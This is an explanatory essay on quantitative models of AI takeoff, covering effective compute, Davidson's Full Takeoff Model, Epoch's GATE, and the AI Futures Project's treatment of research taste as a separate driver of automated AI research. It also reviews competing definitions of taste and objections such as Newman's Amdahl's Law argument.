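# Research taste as a separate variable in models of AI takeoff

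## Effective compute and the takeoff models built on it

A takeoff model is a quantitative forecast of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of the AI research. Most of these models summarise an AI's capability in one number, effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with the quality of the training methods. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model that also tracks research taste as a second number. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

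Whether a model of self-improvement needs a separate variable for research taste depends on what effective compute measures and how earlier models converted it into research progress. If effective compute summarises how capable an AI is, it may already cover taste, because a more capable AI ought to be a better judge of experiments too.

### Effective compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters through a very large number of arithmetic steps, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Two laboratories that spend the same number of FLOP need not end up with equally good models, because one of them may have better algorithms or cleaner data. Software efficiency expresses that difference. It is the performance that a training process gets from each unit of physical compute, relative to a reference date. Effective compute is the product:

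effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a laboratory trains a new model with 4 times the compute of its last one, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 12-fold. With its old methods, the laboratory would have needed 12 times the old compute to get an equally good model. The AI Futures Project similarly defines a future model's effective compute as the training compute that the present-day training process would need to match it.

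Effective compute is attractive because it combines progress in hardware and algorithms in a single measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built its model of AI and the economy on it. *GATE* (2025), the paper on that model, calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for tracking AI capabilities, meaning that a forecaster who knows the total gains nothing by learning how much of it came from hardware and how much from algorithms. The paper bases this claim on studies of scaling laws, in which simple functions of compute predict the performance of AI systems well, and on measurements of software progress, in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. The measure also includes the compute a model uses when it answers. In one worked example, a model that may use 100 times as much of this compute counts as if its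 training run had been 10 times larger.

*GATE* also concedes that the framework "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension" and leaves out the availability and quality of data. The measurements behind it are rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, collects estimates of yearly software progress whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

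Multiplying the two factors also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the essay cites, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A figure such as "3 times as efficient" should therefore come with the scale at which it applies. However, these training runs were small, and the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP up to 10^23, so it is uncertain how far the effect continues at larger scales.

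### The feedback loop

The loop begins when an AI can do some of a laboratory's research. Its work adds to that of the human staff, so the laboratory does research faster. Some of that research produces better algorithms and data, which raise software efficiency. The next model is therefore trained with more effective compute, even on the same chips for the same time. It can do more of the research than its predecessor could, and the cycle repeats without new hardware.

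How fast the cycle turns depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find. Takeoff modellers usually borrow a law for this from growth economics, where Jones introduced it in 1995. The AI Futures Project uses it in this form:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

Here S is software efficiency, dS/dt is its rate of increase, and research effort is the useful research the laboratory does per unit of time. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which equals research effort divided by S^β. The exponent β sets how quickly further gains get harder to find. If β were 0, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, so the laboratory must double its effort to keep its pace, and if β is 2, it must quadruple its effort.

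In the feedback loop, research effort also grows, because better AI contributes more research. If each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by more than 2^β, the next doubling takes less time than the last. This acceleration, which comes from AI improving its own software without more physical compute, is called a software intelligence explosion. If effort is multiplied by less than 2^β, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. Epoch AI's essay adds a reason for doubt, which is that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may not get the big efficiency gains if they appear only at larger training scales.

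The AI Futures Project marks progress around the loop with three milestones.

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that can fully automate AI research, with taste equal to the top human researcher's.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a margin that the project sets at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

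### The Full Takeoff Model

The growth law doesn't define "research effort", so each modeller has to. Tom Davidson did so in the Full Takeoff Model, published in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He defined his milestones by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and asked how long it would take to get from 20% to 100%.

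Davidson's model uses effective compute to measure the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that training the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his central scenario, training AI to do 20% of tasks takes 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training it to do all of them takes 10^36. The model then calculates how quickly the largest training run crosses that gap as software improves, chips get cheaper and spending rises.

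Davidson treats software research as a collection of tasks. At each time step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can perform, and people do the rest. Physical compute for running experiments is another input, like machinery in a model of a factory. A production function combines these inputs so that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A shortage of chips for experiments would therefore limit a laboratory's research even if it had unlimited AI labour.

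He illustrates the effect of automation with a simplified case that leaves machinery and experiments out. Let AI take over half of the tasks. The human staff can now concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output on each task they keep. If the AIs do no more than match that on their own half, total output doubles. But AI systems are easy to copy, so output on the automated half can go far higher, until the human half holds everything back. On Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, unlimited AI labour would bring a further factor of 4 at most, or 8 in all. For an automated share x the multiplier lies between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3:

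| Share of tasks automated | AI matches human output per task | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Davidson derives these figures for the output of the whole economy and applies the same logic to research. The figures describe the immediate boost, but over a longer period faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. From historical data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If spending is used as a proxy for research effort, that corresponds to a β of 0.8 in the growth law. He called the spending data shaky and deliberately chose a cautious rate of software progress for the estimate.

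In Davidson's central scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI also does part of the research and raises output in the wider economy. When he varied the uncertain parameters together, the median length was about 3 years.

More capable AI thus speeds up software research because it can perform more of the tasks and because greater efficiency lets the laboratory run more copies of it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical summary, lists the terms in the production function for software research as capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity, which is the economists' term for whatever raises output without being a measured input. Better choice of experiments would belong in total factor productivity, but the modeller sets the path of that variable in advance,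 so it does not rise as the AI becomes more capable.

Choosing experiments is itself a cognitive task, so the model includes it among the tasks AI takes over, but only as a quantity of work. Once AI performs the task, adding copies increases the number of choices, and the production function does not distinguish a thousand mediocre choices from a few excellent ones.

### GATE

Epoch's model embeds the same loop in an entire economy, in which an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips and research. Its law for software efficiency has the same shape as the one above:

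(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

The exponent φ corresponds to β. I is total dollar investment in software research, λ sets how strongly returns to extra investment diminish, and the constant θ sets how productive the investment is. "Research effort" in GATE is therefore a sum of money, adjusted for diminishing returns. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes GATE and Davidson's model together, as if both used the share of automated tasks, experiment compute and the compute for running AI workers as inputs to research. That description is accurate for Davidson's model but imprecise for GATE, whose software equation contains none of the three.

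GATE also uses the share of automated tasks elsewhere, to model AI's effect on the wider economy. The share stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until AI can do every task. If full automation requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the threshold, each tenfold increase above the threshold automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. In GATE, this automation speeds up software research by raising economic output, which allows more investment in the research. The investment then raises software efficiency.

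*GATE* defends the choice as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labour separately, and argues that counting money makes more sense as AI replaces people in research. A user who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ. But θ stays constant, so for a given level of software efficiency, a million dollars buys the same progress however good or bad the AI's judgement is.

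Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noticed this gap when he reviewed the paper for Epoch. He could not tell how the model accounted for AIs that "become more effective at research as you train with more and more compute", which he counted among the most important questions about takeoff. He also found no separate share of compute for research experiments, although he believed that laboratories used more compute on those than on training or on useful work by finished models. He spent only about three hours on the paper and skimmed some sections, but he was right on both points. The software equation has no term for the quality of the AI doing the research, and the planner divides compute only between training and running models.

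Davidson's model and GATE would both forecast the same progress for two laboratories with equal budgets and staff, the same chips, and AI that can perform the same share of tasks, even if one laboratory learned twice as much from the experiments it chose. A modeller could favour the better laboratory by raising total factor productivity in Davidson's model, or θ in GATE, but would have to do so by hand, since neither quantity depends on what the AI can do.

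## What research taste is and how it is acquired

Forecasters use "research taste" to mean the ability to learn more from the same resources, but they disagree about which skills the term includes. Some leave out the choice of research problem, and one account treats the interpretation of results as a separate ability.

### The definitions in use

The AI Futures Project has one of the broadest definitions of research taste, covering everything from setting directions to learning from results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* contrasts taste with coding, which determines how fast a project can carry out its chosen experiments.

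Eight months earlier, two members of the project had used a slightly narrower definition in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*. *Takeoff Forecast* divides research on AI software into two activities. Experiment selection means thinking up experiments, deciding which to run first and working out what the results imply. Experiment implementation means writing the code, running the experiment and monitoring it. The supplement uses "research taste" as another name for experiment selection, and sums it up as how fast a researcher learns from experiments. It doesn't list setting directions separately, although a team would struggle to rank its experiments without some idea of what it wants to achieve.

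*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test sets the problem in advance, so it covers only the last two abilities, which it calls experimental taste. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in language models, makes a similar distinction between strategic taste, the ability to choose which problem to work on, and tactical taste, the ability to choose how to approach it.

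The distinction between choosing experiments and choosing problems matters because researchers get feedback on them at different speeds. A researcher often knows within hours or days whether an experiment was good, but may wait months to find out whether the problem deserved the effort. An AI could therefore become excellent at designing experiments while remaining poor at choosing problems.

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI development and governance, treats taste as a matter of choosing experiments, not interpreting their results. His essay *You can't skip exploration* names three factors that determine how much a researcher finds out. Throughput is the number of experiments and the amount of data. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the researcher gets from each observation. Exploration quality, which includes taste, is how informative the chosen experiments are. Drawing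 the right conclusion from a puzzling result counts as taste under the other definitions, but as modelling efficiency under Sourbut's.

| Definition | Choosing problems or directions | Choosing and designing experiments | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, as defined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
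| Jaffe and Sherburn, as tested | No | Yes | Yes |
| *You can't skip exploration* | Not listed separately | Yes | No |

### Coding, throughput and general intelligence

An AI or a person can be good at coding without having equally good research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that the first AI to match the best human coders would have the taste of a researcher at about the 25th percentile of a leading company's staff. They expected AI to master coding first because code is plentiful as training data and easy to check, while examples of good judgement about experiments are scarce and hard to check. Jaffe and Sherburn separated the two skills in a test by giving every candidate the same AI coder.

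Taste also differs from experiment throughput, the rate at which a laboratory carries out experiments. A simulation that Eli Lifland programmed in early 2024 models the two separately. According to the outline in *Pseudocode for the model*, research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own duration and expected gain in software efficiency. A team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain relative to the working time it needs. A separate setting limits each team to three experiments at once.

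Lifland gave all his teams the same taste, but his rule can also be used to compare two teams that have equal compute and equally good coders but make different choices. Suppose that all experiments take equally long and that one in ten would give a useful result. A team with a taste of 1 runs whatever it draws, so it gets about 10 useful results from 100 experiments. A team with a taste of 5 wastes a run only when all five of its options are useless, which happens 59% of the time (0.9^5), so it gets about 41. The first team would need about 410 experiments to match that. For this reason *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on compute. Jaffe and Sherburn define it that way too, so a researcher who matches a human expert's score with half the experiment compute has twice the expert's taste.

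The comparison needs many experiments, because in any single experiment the weaker team has about a 6% chance of getting a useful result when the stronger team doesn't. The comparison also depends on what the units of taste mean. In this example, doubling T from 5 to 10 increases the number of useful results only from 41 to 65.

Another simplification in Lifland's rule is that every team always recognises the best of its options. Sourbut compares generating options and judging them to the work of a chef, who has to invent good recipes, and a food critic, who has to tell good ones from bad. In the simulation, every team judges perfectly, and T measures only how many options it considers. A real team with many ideas and poor judgement would do much worse than its T suggests.

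General intelligence is harder to separate from taste. *You can't skip exploration* considers a hypothetical person who is the best reasoner in the world, with inhuman speed and as much general knowledge as everyone else combined. This person would still have to run experiments to discover anything new, because nobody can deduce details that nobody has observed. Better reasoning would help in planning the experiments, a contribution Sourbut calls exploratory planning. But the reasoner would also need a feel for which experiments in the field are likely to yield useful results, and that comes from having worked in it.

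Sourbut concedes that some of what makes a good experimenter carries over between fields. Open-mindedness, playfulness and the habit of looking for surprises are useful in any field, and some people acquire taste faster than others. As evidence that the rest doesn't carry over, he says that experts who change fields almost always need time to get to know the new one before they contribute. This is plausible for people, but he doesn't measure how long they need, and an AI that has read the literature of every field may need less time.

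### Borderline cases

Better taste, better coding or both may let a researcher get the same answer from a smaller experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland think both help. They guess that fast, cheap AI coders would speed up research by 1.2 to 2 times because laboratories would look harder for ways to shrink experiments, and that AI researchers as good as the best humans would speed it up by a further 1.5 to 3 times in the same way.

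Research taste and coding skill can both reduce the compute a study needs, but only taste changes the experiment itself. Suppose an experiment comparing two training methods uses 100 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that train AI. A researcher realises that a much smaller model would be enough to compare them, which reduces the compute to 10 GPU-hours. A programmer then makes the code twice as fast, which reduces it to 5. The tenfold saving comes from taste, because the researcher had to judge what the smaller experiment would show, and the twofold saving comes from coding skill.

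The researcher's judgement could easily have been wrong. A method's advantage can grow with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, so a small experiment can badly underestimate it. Knowing when to trust a small experiment is a large part of taste in AI research.

Deciding whether to stop a run early can take research taste. If a bug has ruined the run, anyone watching can stop it, so Kokotajlo and Lifland class monitoring as implementation. But they also list early stopping among the gains from better AI researchers. Suppose the code works, but a third of the way through, the new method is behind the old one. Some methods start slowly and win in the end, so the researcher needs taste to judge whether this one will recover, and whether they would learn more from the next experiment than from finishing this one. AI systems may be worse at this judgement than at spotting bugs.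 Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Anthropic's AI model Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea mid-run and typically cancelled runs only because of bugs.

A researcher can also save compute by skipping an experiment whose result they can reliably predict, since running it would teach them nothing, however well it was coded. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the ability to predict results as contributing to experimental taste, because it frees compute for questions that are still open. Sourbut takes a similar view of simulations, which he regards as another way of using existing knowledge to guide exploration.

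### One range of skill or two

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, has questioned whether coding and taste are separate skills. Among his uncertainties about the AI Futures Model, he listed the possibility that they are two ends of a continuous range from small tasks to large ones.

Ordinary programming gives some support to this idea. An engineer who fixes a bug guesses at the cause, changes a line, runs the program and draws a conclusion. A scientist running a year-long project does much the same with bigger experiments and longer waits. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves describe research as loops made up of smaller loops, down to writing and testing a piece of code. If Kwa is right, an AI that handles longer and longer coding tasks would acquire research taste without having to learn a different kind of skill.

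Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first AI to match the best coders would already match or nearly match the best researchers. In one of their explanations, this could happen if great engineers and great scientists share the same general habits, such as noticing when they are stuck and making plans, and differ only in what they know.

They also gave a 30% chance that a scientific obstacle separates the two. An engineer can run tests on a program, but there is no quick way to check whether a piece of research has contributed to its field. If AI systems learn best from work that a computer can grade, they would improve quickly at the small end of Kwa's range and slowly at the large end. Excellent taste could then come long after excellent coding, even if both lie on a single range.

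Coding and taste would still affect research differently, because better coding lets a laboratory run more experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. A modeller who accepted Kwa's suggestion might derive both effects from one measure of skill, but would still need to represent both.

### Taste as a stock of experience

Knowledge may be the only difference between a great scientist and a great engineer. Sourbut explains where that knowledge comes from and why it doesn't last. Sourbut treats research as exploration, in which people try things, such as experiments, to find out what happens. Trials picked at random mostly show researchers what they already knew, so researchers who pick them well learn faster.

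Choosing experiments well requires estimating how much each would teach before running it. *You can't skip exploration* treats taste as a learned intuition for this quantity, which decision theorists call the value of information.

Sourbut's next premise is that this feel comes from experience of experiments. Children and young animals have an evolved sense of fun that draws them towards informative play with their own bodies and companions, but nobody has an evolved instinct for which test will reveal most about a new material or an unfamiliar mathematical object. Researchers have to learn that from experiments, either their own or those that others have described to them.

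What researchers learn applies fully only to situations like the ones they learned it from. As a field advances, its open questions become less like the experiments that formed a researcher's intuitions, so those intuitions become less reliable. The essay therefore calls taste a kind of capital that loses value over time, slowly in a settled field and sometimes very fast in AI research. It adds that age and distraction also weaken people's taste but shouldn't affect software.

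These premises imply that taste behaves like a stock. New experiments add to it and the movement of the frontier depletes it, so a researcher who stops learning from experiments will gradually lose it. This conclusion depends most on the premise that taste generalises only in part. If intuitions from old experiments applied equally well to new questions, a researcher could acquire taste once and keep it as the frontier moved. Sourbut gives no figure for the rate of loss.

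The account can be put as an equation. It is an illustration, and Sourbut doesn't use it himself:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K(this year) + e × N

K is the stock of taste, N is the number of experiments the researcher learns from in a year, e is the amount of taste gained from each, and δ is the share of the stock that goes out of date in a year.

Suppose an AI learns from 1,000 experiments a year and gains one unit of taste from each, in a field where half of its accumulated taste goes out of date every year. It has 1,000 units after its first year, 1,500 after its second and 1,750 after its third. At the start of the third year, the laboratory introduces a more capable AI that gains two units from each experiment but learns from only 300 that year, so it finishes the year with 600 units. The new AI is more capable but has about a third as much taste, so a forecaster who knew only which AI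 had more effective compute could not tell which was better at choosing experiments.

How long this lasts depends on the newcomer's access to experiments. If the newcomer also learns from 1,000 experiments in the following year, it ends that year with 2,300 units, while the older AI has 1,875. If it continues to learn from only 300 a year, its stock levels off at 1,200 units (e × N / δ). The older AI's stock approaches 2,000, so the newcomer never catches up.

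The same formula connects taste with throughput. A laboratory that doubles its number of experiments gets more results immediately and, in the long run, twice the stock of taste. But faster progress also moves the frontier, which raises δ. If progress doubles because the laboratory runs twice as many experiments, and δ doubles too, the two effects cancel and the stock doesn't change. If the laboratory instead doubles its progress by choosing better experiments, without running more, δ rises while N doesn't, and the stock shrinks. On these assumptions, an acceleration driven by taste would reduce the stock of taste behind it. How much this would matter in practice depends on the size of δ, which is unknown.

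### Faster ways to acquire taste

An AI with little experience of its own might still acquire taste from textbooks, papers, laboratory notes and interviews with experts, which record other people's experience of experiments. Sourbut accepts that AI systems have already acquired a good deal of taste this way, enough to discuss experimental design sensibly. But he points out that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it, and that much of what experts know is unwritten or secret. He also expects the benefit of reading everything once to fade as the field moves on.

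Suppose the newcomer in the example had started with 1,000 units from reading. It would have ended its first year with 1,100 units instead of 600, still well short of the older AI's 1,750, and after three years only 125 of the original 1,000 would be left. But a laboratory can also give the AI its new records as they appear. If the newcomer learned from all 1,000 of the older AI's experiments each year, and each taught it half as much as one of its own, it would have 1,600 units after one year and 2,400 after two, when the older AI would have 1,875.

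This reply is therefore strongest inside a laboratory that records everything, including failures, and withholds nothing from its own AI. Copies of an AI can also share their observations directly, and *You can't skip exploration* gives this as one reason AI could eventually gather far more experience than any human expert. Sourbut's remaining answer is that the AI would be competing with the combined experience of all the laboratory's researchers, much of which was never written down. How much an AI can learn from the logs depends on the size of that unrecorded part.

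Recent evidence suggests that AI systems can acquire considerable research taste without long experience of doing research. On small tasks with quick feedback, the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested needed less experiment compute than the human experts to reach the same scores. They suggest that this kind of taste may be improving as a by-product of general capability, which counts against a strong version of Sourbut's account. Their tasks are only a weak test of that account, though, because both the models and the experts solved them by tuning, combining or adapting published methods. An AI can learn about published methods by reading, and the account predicts that AIs will struggle mainly where little has been written.

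Better sample efficiency would instead let an AI learn more from each experiment, which raises e in the equation. The usual training methods for AI are known to need far more examples than people do, and Sourbut warns that a "junior researcher" of this kind could cost more to train than a human one. He adds that larger models may be narrowing the gap, and speculates that AI systems could match or exceed people by learning from material they are given while they work, or through light retraining. Kokotajlo and Lifland are less sure that greater size would be enough. They suggest that learning from little data may depend on the basic design of the AI and its training algorithm, in which case someone would have to invent a better one. Because e multiplies N, even a very efficient learner would learn nothing without experiments.

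The other possibility is for an AI to spend longer than any human team could on working out what each result means and how to design the next experiment. Sourbut lists this among AI's natural advantages, but he doubts that it can replace experience. Deliberating involves comparing and refining proposals, and at some point the AI needs taste to judge which is better. He tentatively expects sharply diminishing returns from extra thought until the next result comes in.

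Kokotajlo and Lifland were more optimistic. In a breakdown of the gains from AI researchers as good as the best humans, they guessed that the researchers' quantity would improve taste by a factor of 2 to 8, and their quality by a factor of 1.5 to 5. However, multiplying all the factors in the breakdown gave a speed-up of about 400 times, which they rejected as too high.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried the idea on Claude Opus 5.0, another Anthropic model. They made it keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for abandoning a run, as good experimenters do. It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more money, but the 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the effect could be anything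 from a small loss to about a doubling.

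## Why a limit on experiments led modellers to add taste

A laboratory with unlimited AI coders would still have to wait for its experiments. The coders could code a new training method in minutes, but the laboratory would have to train a model with it to see whether it works, which takes chips and time. Once experiments occupy every available chip, extra coders only make the queue longer. Forecasters call this limit the compute bottleneck.

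The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the limit on experiments to constrain progress even if AI supplied abundant cognitive labour. But they thought AI could learn much more from the same compute by designing experiments better, choosing better research directions and stopping runs early. Their guesses for the overall effect ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

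In the AI Futures Project's model, a shortage of experiment compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how valuable each one is.

### The throughput formula

Thomas Kwa summarised the model's equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Experiment throughput, X, is:

X = (αC^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C stands for experiment compute and L for coding labour, human and AI together, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The modellers raise compute to the power 0.65, so 10 times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as much compute. They raise coding labour to the power of about 0.5, because coders working in parallel duplicate work and wait for each other. A hundred times as many coders therefore get about as much done as the original team working 10 times as fast. The weight α sets the importance of compute relative to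 labour, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The modellers' median estimate of ρ is −0.155.

The sign of ρ determines whether throughput has a ceiling as the laboratory adds coders. If ρ were positive, L^ρ would grow without limit, so enough coders could make up for any shortage of chips. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and throughput approaches α^(1/ρ) × C, which only more compute can raise. If ρ were far below zero, the scarcer input alone would determine throughput. At −0.155, limited compute is much less of a constraint, and extra coders continue to help for a long time, though less and less.

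Suppose that C and L both start at 1 and that α is 0.657, a value chosen for illustration. Throughput also starts at 1. The table shows the effect of adding coders without adding chips. Research effort is taste multiplied by throughput, so the third column gives research effort for a laboratory with a taste of 1, and the last column gives it for a laboratory with a taste of 2.

| Raw coding labour | L | Throughput | Research effort if taste doubles |
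|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 15 | 30 |

A hundredfold increase in coders only doubles throughput, whereas a hundredfold increase in chips raises it about 6 times. Doubling the number of coders adds 12% to throughput at the start, but only 5% after a millionfold increase. Even a trillionfold increase in coding labour would bring throughput to only about 10 times its starting level, still well below the ceiling of 15 times.

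Doubling taste doubles research effort in every row, including the last, because taste is defined as a multiplier. The empirical question is how hard it is for an AI to double its taste.

Under this definition, doubling taste is also a larger improvement than it may seem. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, a researcher who needs half the compute has twice the taste. In the AI Futures Model, the same researcher has less than twice the taste, because compute has diminishing returns and is only one input to throughput. With the values above, the researcher would have about 1.35 times the taste at the start, and 1.57 times (2^0.65) once coding labour was unlimited.

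The ceiling is very uncertain. According to Kwa, the team's 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. At the lower end, automating all coding would make little difference, and at the upper end, compute would hardly limit research until long after AI had transformed research. The ceiling also depends on how short of coders laboratories are today, because a team with too few coders for its chips would gain more from automation.

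Kwa doubted that the formula holds for extreme amounts of labour. The modellers had based its parameters on estimates of what human researchers would achieve with, for example, 10 times the compute. A superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute or coordinate large teams better than people can. He wasn't sure whether either would differ in practice from an increase in taste.

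### The reasoning in *AI 2027*

Modellers were concerned about the limit on experiments before the formula existed. In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered an AI that codes as well as the best human engineers but is much faster and cheap enough to run many copies of. They assumed that it would make coding about 100 times as fast, but estimated that research as a whole would go only about 5 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

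Much of the fivefold gain comes from better use of the chips. A laboratory might give its most valuable project a fifth of its compute. If it gave that project all of its compute today, the project would go perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often be idle or doing minor work while the team wrote code. With AI coders, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, and the project could go nearly 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that being able to concentrate compute in this way would speed up research overall by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They also included gains from running smaller experiments, a factor of 1.2 to 2 from wasting less compute on bugs and runs bound to fail, and a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments.

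Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked what would happen if every researcher worked 30 times as fast with the same chips. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast would therefore make progress only about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Employing 30 times as many of them would speed up progress by a further factor of about 3.

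These are guesses based on a tiny poll, but the later formula gives a similar result. With the illustrative α, a laboratory that loses 90% of its experiment compute keeps about 36% of its throughput, compared with 40% in the 2025 forecast.

The 2025 forecast therefore could not explain further acceleration by speed and numbers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that without better experiment selection, research would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". Latency here is the time each experiment takes, however many chips are available.

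They had two reasons to think that taste could take over. One was the large difference between human researchers. They surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up entirely of its median researchers. The estimate for taste alone was 3.25 times. The other was that they saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns among the best researchers, and so no reason to think people were close to the limit. They estimated that experiment selection could improve by a factor of 1,000 or more beyond the top human level, though they called their reasoning about this ceiling highly speculative.

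In a later step of the forecast, the whole increase in research speed comes from taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI researchers as good as the best humans would speed up research by a factor of 25. Their next milestone was an AI that surpasses the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. They counted each gap as a factor of 3.25, so two gaps multiply the speed-up by about 10 (3.25²), to 250. The 3.25 was the survey's figure for taste, which they used instead of its figure for overall ability because they expected bottlenecks outside engineering to dominate by then.

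The takeoff forecast allowed for scarce compute in these estimates, but the accompanying model of when coding would be fully automated treated labour as the only input to software progress. The AI Futures Project corrected this in December 2025 and found that including experiment compute delayed the predicted date by about a year. In the same update, the team predicted that improvements in taste would be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, because better coding matters less as the shortage of experiment compute starts to limit progress.

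That prediction explains why the team measures AI progress in taste, which it considers a more natural unit than the equivalent number of extra parallel workers that Davidson and Houlden use. In the team's formula, better taste multiplies the result, whereas extra parallel workers count towards L, which has a limited effect.

Members of the team also named ways this account could be wrong. Lifland expects that a laboratory with vast amounts of labour would shift to research that needs less compute. The model leaves this out. Coding would then stay useful for longer, and taste would be less dominant. Kokotajlo wanted to think more about experiments that simply take a long time, because the model assumes compute is the constraint. More chips might not shorten such experiments, but better taste would still help a laboratory choose them well.

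### Newman's objection

Better taste can relieve the bottleneck only once AI has it. Steve Newman, an AI blogger, raised this problem in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's Law is a rule from computing about how much a process can gain when only some of its steps speed up. If one step takes 10% of the total time and can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than 10 times as fast, however fast the other steps become.

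Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this kind of objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't code well, in a laboratory where researchers spend half their time coding and running experiments. Because it would need fewer experiments for each discovery, the laboratory could progress more than twice as fast, even though Amdahl's Law seems to limit the gain to a factor of 2. If every experiment is N times as valuable, progress is N times as fast, even if no step takes less time.

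Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, the speed of experiments and the quality of the choices. AI development also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and better experiments wouldn't necessarily make up for slow work on these. In the discussion that followed, he imagined AI speeding up 190 of 200 activities. If the other 10 make up 1% of the work, development can go at most 100 times as fast, whereas *AI 2027* projected speed-ups of up to 2,000 times.

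He also argued that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire well after it could run them. Until then, he wrote, "an army of very fast poor-experiment-choosers might not be worth much". People would still have to choose the experiments, and the AI's speed would be of little use where it was needed most.

Ryan Greenblatt answered the argument about slow activities with the definition of the milestone. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job at least as well as the best human and 30 times as fast, so no important activity remains at human speed. In Newman's example, the AI would also do the last 1% of the work 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt also argued that the variety of tasks wasn't the real obstacle. His example was pure mathematics, which also involves many activities but which he assumed needs no compute.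 He expected it to progress more than 1,000 times as fast if a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed.

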